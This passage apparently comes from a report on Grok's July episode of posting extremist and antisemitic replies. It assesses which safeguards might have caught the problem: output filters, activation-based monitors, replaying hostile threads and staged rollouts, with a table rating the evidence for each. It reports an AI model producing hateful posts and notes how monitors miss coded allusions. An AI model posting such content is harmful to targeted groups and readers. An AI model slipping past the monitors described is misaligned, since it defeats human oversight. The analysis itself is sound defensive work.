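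The kind of filter still matters. Migliarini and colleagues used one that flagged only 0.09% of Grok's replies, mostly for obscenity, general toxicity and insults. It found no attacks on identity groups, although the collection period included 8 July. X may have removed the worst posts before the researchers collected them, or the filter may have missed hatred expressed without swearing. A language model that reads each reply together with its thread should be better than this filter at recognising open praise for Hitler, but the phrase "every damn time", which Grok used as an antisemitic allusion, is harder to recognise. A filter with a 1% false-positive rate would also hold back about 4,000 harmless replies from the roughly 400,000 Grok replies in the collection.

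In a staged rollout, a developer first uses an update for a small share of replies. If the July update would have produced 500 extremist posts an hour at full scale, a 1% release would have produced five, which might have been enough for staff to notice. A staged rollout limits the damage even if nobody predicts the failure, but staff must read the first replies and be able to undo the change quickly.

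The conclusions about Grok don't all have equally direct support:

| Conclusion | Support |
|---|---|
| Monitors of training would have missed the update | Follows from xAI's account, which outsiders can't verify |
| A reading before the reply could have flagged some extremist posts | Indirect, from experiments on other models |
| Distance from the Assistant would have caused many false alarms | Indirect, from three open models with a more polite default |
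| A direction for extremism, built on Grok's own replies, would have worked better | Reasoning only |
| Replaying hostile threads through the full system would probably have exposed the problem | Fairly direct, since xAI's later ablations imply that it could reproduce the behaviour |
| A filter on finished posts would have stopped the most explicit ones | Plausible, and xAI announced such a block, but without published results |
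| A staged rollout would have reduced the number of bad posts | Simple arithmetic, if staff had noticed the first ones |
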